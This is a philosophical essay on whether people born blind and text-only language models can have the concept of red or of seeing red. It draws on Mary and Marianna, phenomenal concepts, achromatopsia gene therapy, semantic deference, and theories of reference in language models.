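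Aydede and Güzeldere find the same fault in Fodor's theory. Fodor allows a concept to have many causes, but holds that it is about the one on which the others depend. For example, a white wall in red light may make someone think "red", but only because red things do. If red things stopped having this effect, the wall would too, but not the reverse. However, red things depend on the visual state in the same way. If the visual state no longer led to the thought, red things would not either, but the visual state could still lead to the thought if red things stopped producing that state. So Fodor's theory also implies that the concept is about the visual state. Aydede and Güzeldere think part of the solution is that people use color to recognize things outside their bodies, such as robins and tomatoes, so it makes sense to treat the concept of red as being about those things too.

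Their conclusion about blindness resembles Harman's. They classify red as a *sensory* concept, meaning one so closely tied to a kind of sensory state that people normally have to be in that state to acquire it. Nobody can learn this concept from a book, though someone who has never seen a robin can learn the concept of a robin that way. Citing Shepard and Cooper, they add that blind people can form a non-sensory conception of color.

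Much of this follows from their definition of a sensory concept. Blind people cannot acquire the concept of red in the way sighted people do, but they may still have another concept that carries information about the same color. A blind person's concept may fit Dretske's definition rather well. She learns what color things are from many different speakers, braille labels, talking color meters, and inference, as when a tomato feels ripe and she concludes that it is red. No single kind of state links red things to her thoughts about them, much as no single visual state links robins to thoughts about robins. But nearly all these routes involve somebody's use of the word "red", so a critic could say that her concept is really about whatever people call "red".

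Aydede and Güzeldere point to a more serious difficulty, which is that a sentence such as "the shirt is red" can inform a listener about the shirt only if she already understands "red". Someone who has the concept can learn from such sentences which things are red, but it is less clear how someone who lacks the concept could acquire it from them.

Most people can think about enriched uranium without having had direct contact with it, because what they have heard and read comes originally from people who have. This example, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, suggests that people who have never seen red can think about it too, but whether red is like uranium depends on what colors are. Aydede and Güzeldere assume that red is a complicated physical property of surfaces, which sighted people detect without knowing what it consists of. If so, sighted people are just better at detecting red, and learning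 about it from them seems much like learning about uranium from a chemist. But if being red partly means looking a certain way, someone who doesn't know how red things look doesn't fully know what red is.

### Can text link a model to red?

A text-only model has learned only from other people's words. In 1990 Harnad compared a computer's symbols to a Chinese dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from that dictionary could look up word after word without learning what any of them stands for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighboring islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in each castaway's place. If one of them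 asks whether the red berries are safe to eat, the octopus may give a sensible answer, although it has never encountered a berry or anything red.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part of the story because language models now give plausible answers to such questions. The remaining worry is that the octopus's messages might mean nothing even if the castaways could never detect the switch. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most commonly accepted view is that text-only models cannot solve Harnad's problem. But in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

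Anders Søgaard argues that text alone is probably enough to learn what words refer to, because patterns in how people use words reflect a world that is much the same for everyone. In 2023 he and two colleagues compared 12 text-only models with 14 models trained only on images, and found that a simple formula could convert one kind of model's vectors into the other's. If text preserves enough of the world's asymmetries, there may be only one good way to match "red" with a color. This would solve the symmetry problem but not Newman's. The researchers could find the formula because they had both sets of vectors, whereas a text-only model has only its own. Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations. Such studies could show how much of the structure of color a model has captured, but if Newman is right, they could not by themselves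 show that the structure is one of colors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions to supply what is missing. First, the model's internal states must carry information about things in the world, even if only indirectly. Text can provide this information because people write about tomatoes partly as a result of seeing, growing and eating them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a similar account of reference in a model, which would arise from the relational traces that people's talk about things has left in language.

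Suppose that on another planet tomatoes and blood are green and grass is red, but the inhabitants call green things "red" and red things "green". Suppose also that their texts match ours word for word, leaving aside physics books and anything else that would reveal the difference. A model trained there could have exactly the same weights as one trained here. But on a causal theory, its vector for "red" would be about green, because green things led the inhabitants to write those sentences. This answers Newman's objection, since the origin of the text determines which colors the structure represents. A person born blind could likewise have the same beliefs on either planet but be thinking about different colors, whereas a sighted person's visual states would differ between the planets.

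Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition is that the states exist *because* they carry this information. Natural selection favored cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges because they do so, and therefore it is an error when one fires with no edge present. Something similar may happen to language models after they have learned to predict text. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired the function of carrying information about the world. Calling ripe tomatoes blue is then a mistake about tomatoes as well as a bad prediction about words.

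This probably doesn't apply to color. BERT, which was never trained on human rankings, already had some of the structure of color, so rankings cannot be the reason the structure first appeared, though they might help to preserve it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. The clearest cases come from board games, where keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict legal moves. Color words are used less consistently, and a state that helps to predict the word "red" has to fit the Red Army and companies in the red as well as tomatoes. In a later post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of models' states may be partly or fully "alien". A model's nearest equivalent of the concept of red might be about something that only partly overlaps with red.

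In *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Yetman (2025) makes the bolder proposal that text written by people can be a source of perceptual signal, as light and sound waves are. Creatures that are suitably receptive to light and sound can use them to perceive the world. Yetman argues that text carries enough information to play the same role, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the right way. He concludes that a model can connect its symbols to the world without images or sounds, but he doesn't claim that the model perceives anything. The comparison is fair to the extent that light from a banana and a sentence about it can both carry information about its color. But the light carries this information whether or not anyone finds it interesting, while writers often don't bother to mention that a banana is yellow. A model may therefore need an enormous amount of text to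 learn what a sighted person could learn by looking once.

Some philosophers think no amount of text would be enough to give a model the concept of red. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) compares language to a codebook. Text contains the entries' labels and the relations between them, but the senses supply the content, and a model without senses can only infer an entry's content from related entries. This comparison describes well what a text-only model lacks, but it assumes that what the senses supply is part of the concept, which is the point in dispute. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them. By that standard, a person born blind is as well grounded as anyone, at least in general, and a language model is not grounded at all.

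Chalmers suspects that a being without senses would understand red only partially. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that a language model's states can refer to things in the world, and leave open whether the model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why reference matters if it is not evidence of understanding. The question is a good one, because the color meter in the packing plant satisfies both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference. Its states vary with the color of the object in front of it, and its makers kept the design because of this. Nobody would say that the meter has the concept of red, since it cannot infer anything, even that a red thing is colored.

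Carrying information about red is therefore not enough for having the concept, and if Newman is right, neither is knowing how red relates to other colors. A text-only model handles the relations between colors better than the meter does, but its connection to red things is much less direct. A person born blind can reason about red, and she can learn that the shirt in her hands is red by asking someone who can see it. She cannot tell by looking, but that counts against her having the concept only if Harman and Peacocke are right that the concept requires this ability.

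## Is there a concept of seeing red that only experience can give?

John Locke believed that nobody could understand the word "scarlet" without having seen the color. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he tells of a studious blind man who consulted his books and friends about colors and one day boasted that he knew what scarlet was. The man said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought one could explain "rainbow" to someone who had seen the colors but never a rainbow, by describing its shape and the order of its bands. He thought one could not explain "scarlet" this way to someone who had never seen it, because the color has no parts to describe.

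David Hume agreed, writing in 1748 that a blind man can form no notion of colors. He held that every simple idea copies an earlier sensation, and he expected that a blind man who gained his sight would also gain the ideas of colors. But Hume gave an exception to this rule. If a man had seen every shade of blue except one, and someone laid out the others from darkest to lightest, Hume thought he would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify changing the rule. The exception would not help a person born blind, because she has seen no neighboring shades from which to imagine the missing one.

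If Hume meant every notion of color, the experiments with blind adults count against him, because someone who can work out that one purple thing may be redder than another has some notion of red. Most philosophers who side with Locke and Hume today defend a narrower thesis, which Ball states in order to reject it: people can have certain concepts only if they have had a certain kind of experience. These "phenomenal concepts" are concepts of experiences, not of surfaces. On this view, a blind woman could have the concept of red, and could think of seeing red as the experience that red things usually cause, but she would lack the concept of that experience that sighted people get from having it.

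### Mary and Marianna

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, from 1982, is the usual argument that a person without color experience is missing something. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything that physics, chemistry and brain science could ever say about color vision. Then she leaves and sees a red rose. Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

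1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical truth about color vision.
2. When she sees the rose, she learns a truth about what it is like to see red.
3. So nobody could deduce that truth from the physical truths alone.
4. So some truths are not physical, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

Many physicalists accept the first three steps and reject the last. They reply that Mary already knew the fact and now knows it under a new concept. This reply works only if there are concepts Mary could not have had in her room, which is why physicalists have written so much of the literature on phenomenal concepts.

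Mary presumably knows that the rose is red, so she gains a new way of thinking about a color and a name for it at the same moment. Nida-Rümelin (1995), in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, separates the two with a second character, Marianna, who has also grown up without colors. Before she goes outside, psychologists redecorate her house with walls and tables of every color. They do not tell her what the colors are called, and they keep her from seeing tomatoes, leaves or anything else whose color she has heard about. Then they show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide, and ask which one is the color of the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful the sky is in summer, so she chooses the red slide, which she finds the most beautiful.

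What does Marianna now believe about the sky? She would still say that it looks blue, as people have always told her, but she expects it to look like the red slide. Nida-Rümelin marks the difference with subscripts:

- Marianna believes that the sky appears blue_np to normally sighted people.
- Marianna believes that the sky appears red_p to normally sighted people.

"np" stands for nonphenomenal belief, which a person can pick up from conversation, and "p" stands for phenomenal belief, which requires knowing the color from experience. Marianna is not irrational, since she does not know that the color on her chosen slide is called "red".

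After seeing the slides, Marianna can ask whether the sky looks like *this* color or like one of the other three, which she could not ask before. She finds out only when she goes outside. Nida-Rümelin counts being able to ask this as progress in itself, even though Marianna can now also make a new kind of mistake, attaching a color appearance to the wrong name. A blind woman who says that the sky is blue cannot make this mistake, because she has no color appearances.

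Marianna guessed which name went with which slide, but she might have been able to work it out from the asymmetries among the hues, such as the lightness of yellow. Someone who has never seen a color could know the same facts but would have no color experiences to match with the names.

Nida-Rümelin argues that having the phenomenal belief takes more than being able to point to the right color. Her example is a blind person with an instrument that identifies colors, much like the meter in the tomato-packing plant. This person could point to something blue and say, correctly, that the sky looks like *this* to sighted people, but she would still lack the belief that Marianna acquires when she goes outside.

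### What would such a concept consist of?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes four concepts that can all refer to the same mental quality, the one that sighted people's experiences normally have when they look at something red. The last column applies his definitions to a person born blind:

| Concept | Rough meaning | Person born blind |
|---|---|---|
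| Community relational | the quality that red things typically cause in normal people in my community | has it |
| Individual relational | the quality that red things typically cause in me | understands the description, but nothing fits it |
| Demonstrative | this quality, whatever it is | has no color experience to attend to |
| Pure phenomenal | the quality as it is in itself | lacks it, if only experience can supply it |

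Chalmers calls the pure concept R. He argues that it must differ from the others because Mary can use it to make discoveries. She learns that the quality red things cause in other people is R. Even the thought "this quality is R" is informative. Chalmers compares her to Jack, who is about to see Jill's favorite shape. When Jill shows it to him, he can think that her favorite shape is *this* one, but he can also think that it is a circle, and the second thought describes the shape. Marianna has the pure concept R but wrongly believes that R is the quality blue things cause in other people.

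A blind woman would use the community concept to think "I am seeing red". On Chalmers's account, her thought would concern the same quality as a sighted person's, even though she lacks the pure concept. It is harder to see how a text-only model could have even the community concept. That concept includes the idea of a quality that experiences have, and the model, unlike the blind woman, has no other senses to get that idea from.

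Chalmers assumes that no physical or functional description captures what R captures, and he warns readers who disagree that they might want to stop reading. He also says little about what happens in someone's mind when she uses the concept. Physicalists have tried harder to explain this, because they want to accept the concept without accepting that it refers to anything nonphysical.

The philosopher Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are *recognitional*. Someone who has had a kind of experience can tell when it happens again, and can think of it as "that kind" without describing it. People born blind and text-only models have no visual experiences to recognize, so on Loar's view they lack the concept of seeing red. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, objects to using recognition to settle what such concepts refer to. If a concept refers to whatever its owner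 would recognize as fitting it, she can never recognize something wrongly. Two people might also recognize exactly the same birds even though one is thinking of a particular bird and the other of its species.

Papineau's own earlier theory compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. A quotation mentions a word by containing it, and Papineau suggested that people similarly think about an experience with a mental term of the form "the experience: ___". They fill the gap with the experience itself or with a re-creation of it in imagination. Ned Block holds a related view, that in the basic use of such a concept, people think about a quality by using an instance of it in a current experience or a mental image. These theories explain why Mary could not form the concept in her room, since she had nothing to put in the gap. They also raise a question about people who see normally but cannot form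 mental images, and they could make higher-order thought theory circular if the higher-order thought has to contain the conscious experience it is meant to explain.

But Papineau came to think that his theory wrongly ruled out some true thoughts. The day after she sees the rose, Mary could truly think "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it". If every use of the concept had to contain the experience or an image of it, this thought would be false whenever she had it. Papineau therefore now models phenomenal concepts on the concepts people use to think about things they have perceived. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird stores a sensory template of it, which becomes active when they see the bird again or imagine it. They attach what they learn about the bird, such as what it eats, to this template.

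Locke's blind man would have had a template for the sound of a trumpet but none for anything visual. On this account, he had a phenomenal concept of hearing a trumpet and used it as the best available substitute for the visual concept he lacked. A text-only model may have collected far more information about red things than he did, but it has no sensory template to attach that information to.

### Could Mary have worked it out?

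The claim that only experience can give someone the concept of seeing red is probably false if taken strictly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes Swamp Mary, whose brain is rearranged by lightning just before she leaves her room. By coincidence, it ends up exactly as it would have been after she saw a red rose. She doesn't hallucinate red, but she can now imagine and recognize it as well as anyone. As Alter points out, a sighted person who is neither looking at nor picturing anything red is in much the same state and knows what red is like, so it seems unfair to deny that Swamp Mary knows too. Philosophers have invented similar cases since the 1960s, some involving surgeons instead of lightning.

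Dennett argues for the stronger conclusion that Mary could have used her scientific knowledge to find out what red is like. His example is RoboMary, a robot whose color system is locked so that it registers only shades of gray. She looks at a tomato and notes the state it puts her in, state A. She then builds a model of herself with the color system unlocked and calculates the state the tomato would have put her in, state B. She adjusts her settings until she is in state B. She has still never experienced red, but she is now in the state that experiencing it would have left her in, so she knows what red is like.

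Alter replies that RoboMary cheats. She uses her knowledge of physics to change herself, and the change gives her the knowledge she wanted. The knowledge argument requires only that she could not have *deduced* it. Similarly, if a visitor from the future gave you a device that put your brain in the state of someone who knows that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees, you would know the sum without having deduced it, even if the device worked only while you were thinking about Euclid's axioms. Dennett answers that he sees no sharp line between deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge to learn something new.

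On Jackson's argument, Alter is more convincing than Dennett, because the argument's third step is about deduction. But Alter also concedes much to Dennett, since his distinction makes past experience only the usual way of getting the concept. The distinction makes little practical difference to people born blind, who can learn what sighted people's brains do when they see red but cannot adjust their own brains to match. RoboMary is also a poor guide to text-only models, although developers can adjust a model's settings. She starts with a working color system that someone has locked, while a text-only model has no color system whose responses it could calculate.

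Pete Mandik also attacks the intuition behind the argument. A neural model of color vision predicts that people who stare at a color and then look elsewhere can see afterimages in colors that no surface ever has, such as a yellow as dark as black and an orange more intense than any orange object. Mandik imagines two people who have seen all the ordinary colors. Hyperbolic Mary knows the theory and Larry does not, so the afterimages will surprise Larry more. Mandik argues that if an ordinary person cannot even guess that these experiences are possible, nobody should rely on intuition to say what Mary could not know in advance. This is a fair warning, but as Alter says, it gives no reason to think that Hyperbolic Mary could deduce what the strange orange looks like. She has also already seen plenty of orange, so she is closer to Hume's man with the missing shade than to someone born blind.

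David Rosenthal's *There's Nothing about Mary* (2019) describes Mary as having all the factual knowledge about conscious visual experience that anyone can get from any source, which would seem to leave no further fact for her to learn. Rosenthal thinks people believe otherwise because they take mental qualities to be conscious by their very nature, a view he rejects. His *Qualities and Consciousness* argues that if this view were true, how the qualities appear in consciousness would settle what they are, and nobody could describe them informatively. Even calling a quality the one that results from seeing a ripe tomato would not help, because that quality might differ undetectably from person to person.

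Rosenthal instead identifies a mental quality by its place in a quality space, which orders the qualities of one sense by what a perceiver can tell apart. Anyone can then learn a description of the quality of seeing red, even if they have never seen. Mandik explains in *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness* that Rosenthal also holds that what a state is like for someone is simply how it seems to them to be in it, and that their thoughts about their own states determine how it seems. When Mary sees the rose, it seems to her for the first time that she is seeing red. This is a large change in her mental life, but it does not require a concept she could not have had before.

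Of these accounts, this one makes it easiest for people born blind to have a concept of seeing red. A blind woman who knows how colors are related, and knows that the relations hold among visual states, has an informative concept of seeing red. She may have only a rough grasp of the ordering, as many of Marmor's early-blind students did, but she could fill that gap by learning more. Newman's objection is that the ordering alone does not determine that the things ordered are sensory states, so a text-only model that recovers the ordering has only part of what is needed. Ball, and later Michael Tye, reject phenomenal concepts for another reason, which is that a speaker can have a concept by relying on other people who use the word.

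### People who had never seen color

The closest thing to a real Mary may have been Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born in 1942 with achromatopsia. People with this condition have no working cones, the cells in the eye that respond to color. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, Nordby recounts that he saw only black, white and shades of gray, and that red looked nearly black to him even in bright light. As a child he put his red and black building blocks in the same pile. Other people found it funny to ask him the colors of ties and scarves, so he memorized the colors of his own clothes and learned rules of thumb, for example that very dark glass was usually cobalt blue.

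He also learned to pick out red by eye in some conditions. At school, his teacher hung up the alphabet with the vowels in red and the consonants in black. They looked the same to him until one dark morning, when the lights were on and the vowels looked dark gray. Later he found that a red pattern on a tablecloth became almost white when he looked at it through a red plastic salad bowl, and he thought about mounting strips of colored plastic in his glasses so that he could name any color. He could sometimes apply the word "red" correctly by sight, but nobody would say that he was seeing red in the ordinary sense.

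Nordby knew the physics of color and the physiology of the cells that detect it. He writes that none of this helps him to understand "the true nature of colours", and that learning how artists have used colors did not help either. Most believers in phenomenal concepts would predict this. But it is one man's report about himself, and we cannot tell from it whether he lacked a concept or only the experience. Rosenthal could accept the whole report and say that seeing red had never seemed like anything to Nordby. Nordby also did not know everything that Mary knows, so more science might have helped him.

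Doctors have since begun to treat the condition by putting working copies of the faulty gene into the eye. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) tested four patients treated this way in one eye. Standard tests had found no sign of color vision, but the patients kept saying that red things on dark backgrounds looked different from before. DeMarco reports in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that one of them sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, saying that it looked "glowing" and asking what color it was. Another said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen.

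The researchers hid a red stripe among gray stripes of many different shades, so that nobody could find it by its lightness. All four patients could find it with the treated eye but not with the untreated one. Two could detect only red, one could detect red and yellow, and one could detect red, yellow and cyan. Most people notice a red circle among gray ones at once, however many gray ones there are, but these patients had to search, and took longer as the number grew. McKyton says the tests do not establish whether the patients can tell one color from another. Results from other trials are also uneven. In one, 6 of the 23 participants had positive results for color vision, according to a 2024 review, *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*.

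Hume expected that restoring a blind person's sight would give them the ideas of colors along with the sensations. These patients gained much less. One possible reason is that the brain has to learn to use the new signals. The only child, who was seven, improved more than the three adults. Jackson can stipulate that Mary's brain is ready for color when she leaves her room, but we can't assume this of a real person who has never seen color.

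The woman with the bedspread was in something like Marianna's position. She had noticed a new way for things to look, and she had to ask for its name. When McKyton told her the flowers were red, she learned what to call their color, but it is less clear what she should call her experience. If "seeing red" means having the experience that red things now cause in her, she was seeing red. If it means having the experience that red things cause in most people, she may not have been, because a glow that stands apart from the screen does not sound much like what most people see when they look at a red flower. A person born blind can understand both meanings without having had either experience. Nobody yet knows how similar the two experiences are, and the woman could not find out by attending to the glow.

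## Can a speaker have the concept by relying on people who see?

People use many words for things they cannot recognize. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew that both are trees, but nothing he believed about elms set them apart from beeches. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "That is a beech", he would have said something false, so "beech" must have meant beeches when he used it. Putnam explained this by a "division of linguistic labor", in which some speakers can tell the two trees apart and everyone else relies on them to settle which trees the words apply to.

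In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He described a man who has arthritis in his ankles and who, when his thigh begins to hurt, tells his doctor that he has arthritis there too. The doctor explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh, and the man admits his mistake. Burge concluded that the man had been thinking about arthritis, but had a false belief about where it can occur. Suppose the man instead had a private concept of "tharthritis", a disease of joints and thighs, and was wrong only about which word to use for it. Then he should tell the doctor that he was right all along and that they are quibbling over a word. It would also be hard to see how he and his doctor could both believe that he has arthritis in his ankles.

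Ball finds these arguments decisive. Putnam knew little about elms and the patient was mistaken about arthritis, but each had the concept because he belonged to a community of speakers and let its practice determine what his word applied to. Philosophers use the term "deferential" for concepts that people can have in this way.

### What Mary could wonder about in her room

If the concept of seeing red is deferential, Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could have acquired it from people outside. Ball points out that people make mistakes about experiences much as Burge's patient did about arthritis. Some people think that nausea is a kind of pain, and many of them would accept correction. Some philosophers even deny that there are any experiences, and other people take them to be wrong, which they could not be if they lacked the concept. A critic might reply that the concept Mary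 lacks is too private for any word to express. But anyone who has it could coin a word for it, such as "red-p", that others could then learn.

Ball supports his conclusion with three arguments modeled on Burge's. In one, Mary leaves her room and says, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This seems true, and it implies that she now knows what she once wondered about. Ball contrasts it with a case about Venus, also called Hesperus and Phosphorus. Suppose someone who had only the concept of Hesperus used to wonder whether Hesperus is bright. He later learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus and that Phosphorus is bright. He would be wrong to say that he used to wonder whether *Phosphorus* is bright, because he could not yet think of the planet that way. If Mary had gained a new concept, her sentence should be wrong for the same reason.

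This argument doesn't show that Mary, in her room, had the concept that people get from seeing red. A woman can truly say, "I used to wonder who broke my window, but now I know", even if the culprit is a neighbor she had never heard of when she began to wonder. She had the concepts needed to ask the question but lacked one needed to answer it. Similarly, Mary could have had *a* concept of seeing red, as Ball says, and still have lacked the one that people get from the experience.

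The next argument is that Mary shares beliefs with people who see colors, which she could not do if those beliefs involved a concept she lacks. For example, they all believe that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that people with color vision have Mary's concept as well as the one she lacks, and that the beliefs they share with her involve only Mary's. Ball objects that they would then have two thoughts for every sentence expressing such a belief, and nobody notices having two.

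Ball's last argument is that a new concept would bring an implausible number of new beliefs. Before she leaves her room, Mary already has many beliefs about seeing red, including that it is not a number. If she gained a new concept on leaving, she would have to learn all of this again, but nobody would expect her to be surprised that seeing red is not a number. One objection is that she may not be surprised because she already knew that whatever other people call "seeing red" is not a number. Ball replies that she also knew, in the same indirect way, that there is something it is like to have the experience they call "seeing red", and yet what it is like does surprise her.

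This is the weakest of the three arguments, because new beliefs need not be surprising. Anyone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus can immediately form many unsurprising new beliefs about Phosphorus. Ball concedes that his opponents could accept all these consequences, but says they would then have no good reason to resist treating the arthritis case the same way.

Michael Tye, who had once defended phenomenal concepts, reached nearly the same view in 2009. According to de Sá Pereira's *In Defense of type-A Materialism* (2016), his main reason is that people who have never had an experience can still agree and disagree with others about it, which requires a shared concept. Tye thinks Mary gains acquaintance with red, which is knowledge of a thing rather than of a fact.

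De Sá Pereira objects that Mary needs a second concept to ask certain questions. In his version of the story, a scientist who has never had an orgasm takes a hormone and has an unfamiliar sensation. She can wonder whether *this* is what she has studied or only a side effect. Her question would make no sense if she had only one concept of the sensation. But her second concept may be just "this". Ball does not count "this" as a phenomenal concept, because Mary could already use it in her room for whatever she was attending to.

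### Having a concept and mastering it

Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept before she leaves her room, and suggests that she gains *mastery* of it afterward. Someone who knows almost no chemistry can know that water is H2O because a chemist told him, but only the chemist has mastered the concepts involved. Tye had objected that Mary would then discover nothing, since someone who remarks to an expert that a certain tree is an elm, and repeats the remark after becoming an expert himself, knows the same fact both times. Alter answers with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a reliable source tells a pre-Socratic philosopher that matter is energy. The philosopher knows this on her authority, and when she later teaches him the physics, he comes to understand what he already knew. Alter thinks we can reasonably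 call this a discovery.

In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball replies that the philosopher's discoveries are the many new facts he learns in the physics lessons. It would be bizarre for him to say, "I never knew that matter is energy, but now I know", whereas Mary would naturally say the same about what it is like to see red. Similarly, Putnam could not have discovered in a botany class that elms are trees.

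Ball also argues that mastery covers too many different things to explain much. Mastery of the piano includes technique, interpretation and improvisation, so saying that a recital failed because the pianist lacked mastery explains little about what went wrong. Alter had pointed out that a person who has merely heard of prime numbers cannot prove that there are infinitely many. Ball replies that someone who wrongly believes that 1 is a prime number also lacks full mastery but could still follow the proof. It therefore matters which part of mastery a person lacks, and Mary, who cannot recognize or imagine red, can still reason about it as well as anyone.

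Bénédicte Veillet defended phenomenal concepts in 2012 by denying that Mary has the phenomenal concept of red. Veillet imagines Annie, a beginner in astronomy who has the concept of Hesperus and hears only that "Phosphorus" is another name for it. Annie can use the new name in conversation, but she probably uses it to express the concept she already had. Mary might do the same with a coined word such as "red-p", using it to mean something like "the experience other people have when they see red". Veillet can also explain why people with color vision don't notice having two sets of thoughts, since they rarely have reason to use the kind of concept Mary has.

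Annie's case shows that a speaker can pick up a word without picking up the concept other people express with it, but it does not show that this happens to Mary. Mary does differ from Burge's patient, who actually has arthritis and is right about most of it. He is more like someone who calls a few orange things red. But a person who has never seen an elm can presumably have the concept of an elm, so having a concept does not always require contact with the thing. The two sides disagree about whether concepts of experience require it, and Burge's example cannot settle that.

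### Relying on people who see

The case for deference is strong for the concept of red itself. A woman born blind uses "red" in conversation, asks sighted people what color her shirt is, intends the word to mean what they mean by it, and accepts correction. About half the blind participants in one study did not call bananas yellow. If someone told them that bananas are yellow, they would presumably conclude that they had been wrong about bananas, and would have no reason to insist that "yellow" meant something else to them. Burge's patient likewise concluded that he had been wrong about arthritis.

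Besides deferring to sighted speakers, blind adults know that red is a color, that it is close to orange, and that the colors of some artifacts have a function. If a blind woman knew only that "red" is a word other people use, her concept might amount to "whatever people call 'red'", and she could share few beliefs with anyone who spoke another language. But a blind woman in London and a sighted man in Paris can both believe that tomatoes are red without having any beliefs about each other's word for red.

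Mark Crimmins argued in 1989 that a blind person can have the *idea* of red but not the concept. Ball compares this to Alter's distinction between having a concept and mastering it. But if a concept is a component of thoughts, and the idea of red lets a blind woman think that tomatoes are red, then her idea is already a concept.

The concept of seeing red is a harder case. Botanists can all examine the same elm, but the people a blind woman relies on can each attend only to their own experiences. Ned Block has argued that if people who sort colors in the same way often had inverted experiences, the public word "red" could not stand for any one quality of experience. A blind woman who deferred to such people could not use the word to pick out one quality, but neither could they when they talked to one another. If sighted people's experiences of red are largely alike, a blind woman who relies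 on them can think about the quality those experiences share.

Blind people could think of seeing red as the state that red things normally produce in sighted people, but no experiment has shown that they do. If deference is enough for having the concept, they don't need to think of it that way. They only have to intend "seeing red" to mean what others mean by it, and to understand enough about seeing to take part in conversations about it. Whether a concept held this way could help to make a state conscious is a separate question.

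### Can a text-only model defer?

A text-only model also got its words from people who see. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare such models with Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which said he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not have said anything about anybody. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

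A model that trains on the same sentence receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words could refer to things even though it has only received text. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that he could talk about Peano. His case suggests that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy is human and presumably means something by his messages, and it is not clear that a model does.

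Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very slight intention may be enough, one that a small child could have without being able to describe it. They leave open whether language models have even this slight an intention.

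Some philosophers try to explain reference without requiring this intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), start from Kripke's account but think philosophers have modeled reference too closely on human beings. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. On this view, a model's "red" could refer to red because red things are the main source of what people write using the word. Koch also defends a causal account inspired by Kripke, for names and words that stand for kinds of things.

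Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to copying machines in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). The words in a photocopied book still mean something, although the photocopier intends nothing, and they argue that a model's words can likewise derive meaning from its training text. This derived meaning may be enough for the model's word "red" to refer to red things, but it gives no reason to think that the model has the concept of red, any more than a photocopier does.

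Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone cannot determine what it refers to. Wherever people have used "water" for water, oxygen has also been present, because water contains it, so the history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen. "Red" raises the problem that Dretske's and Fodor's theories faced, because its history involves visual states as well as red surfaces. A defender of borrowing could reply that earlier speakers have already settled which of these "red" refers to, so a newcomer only has to adopt their usage. But for Kripke, adopting it requires intending to use the word as they did.

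*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, and everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her statement is still false if she meant the animal. The paper argues that a model cannot mean either one, because it learned only to predict tokens and encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. The vector is the same only where the word enters the model. Later layers revise it using the surrounding words, so the model can represent the two senses differently. The paper's more basic objection remains, because a system might predict which sense fits a sentence without meaning anything by it.

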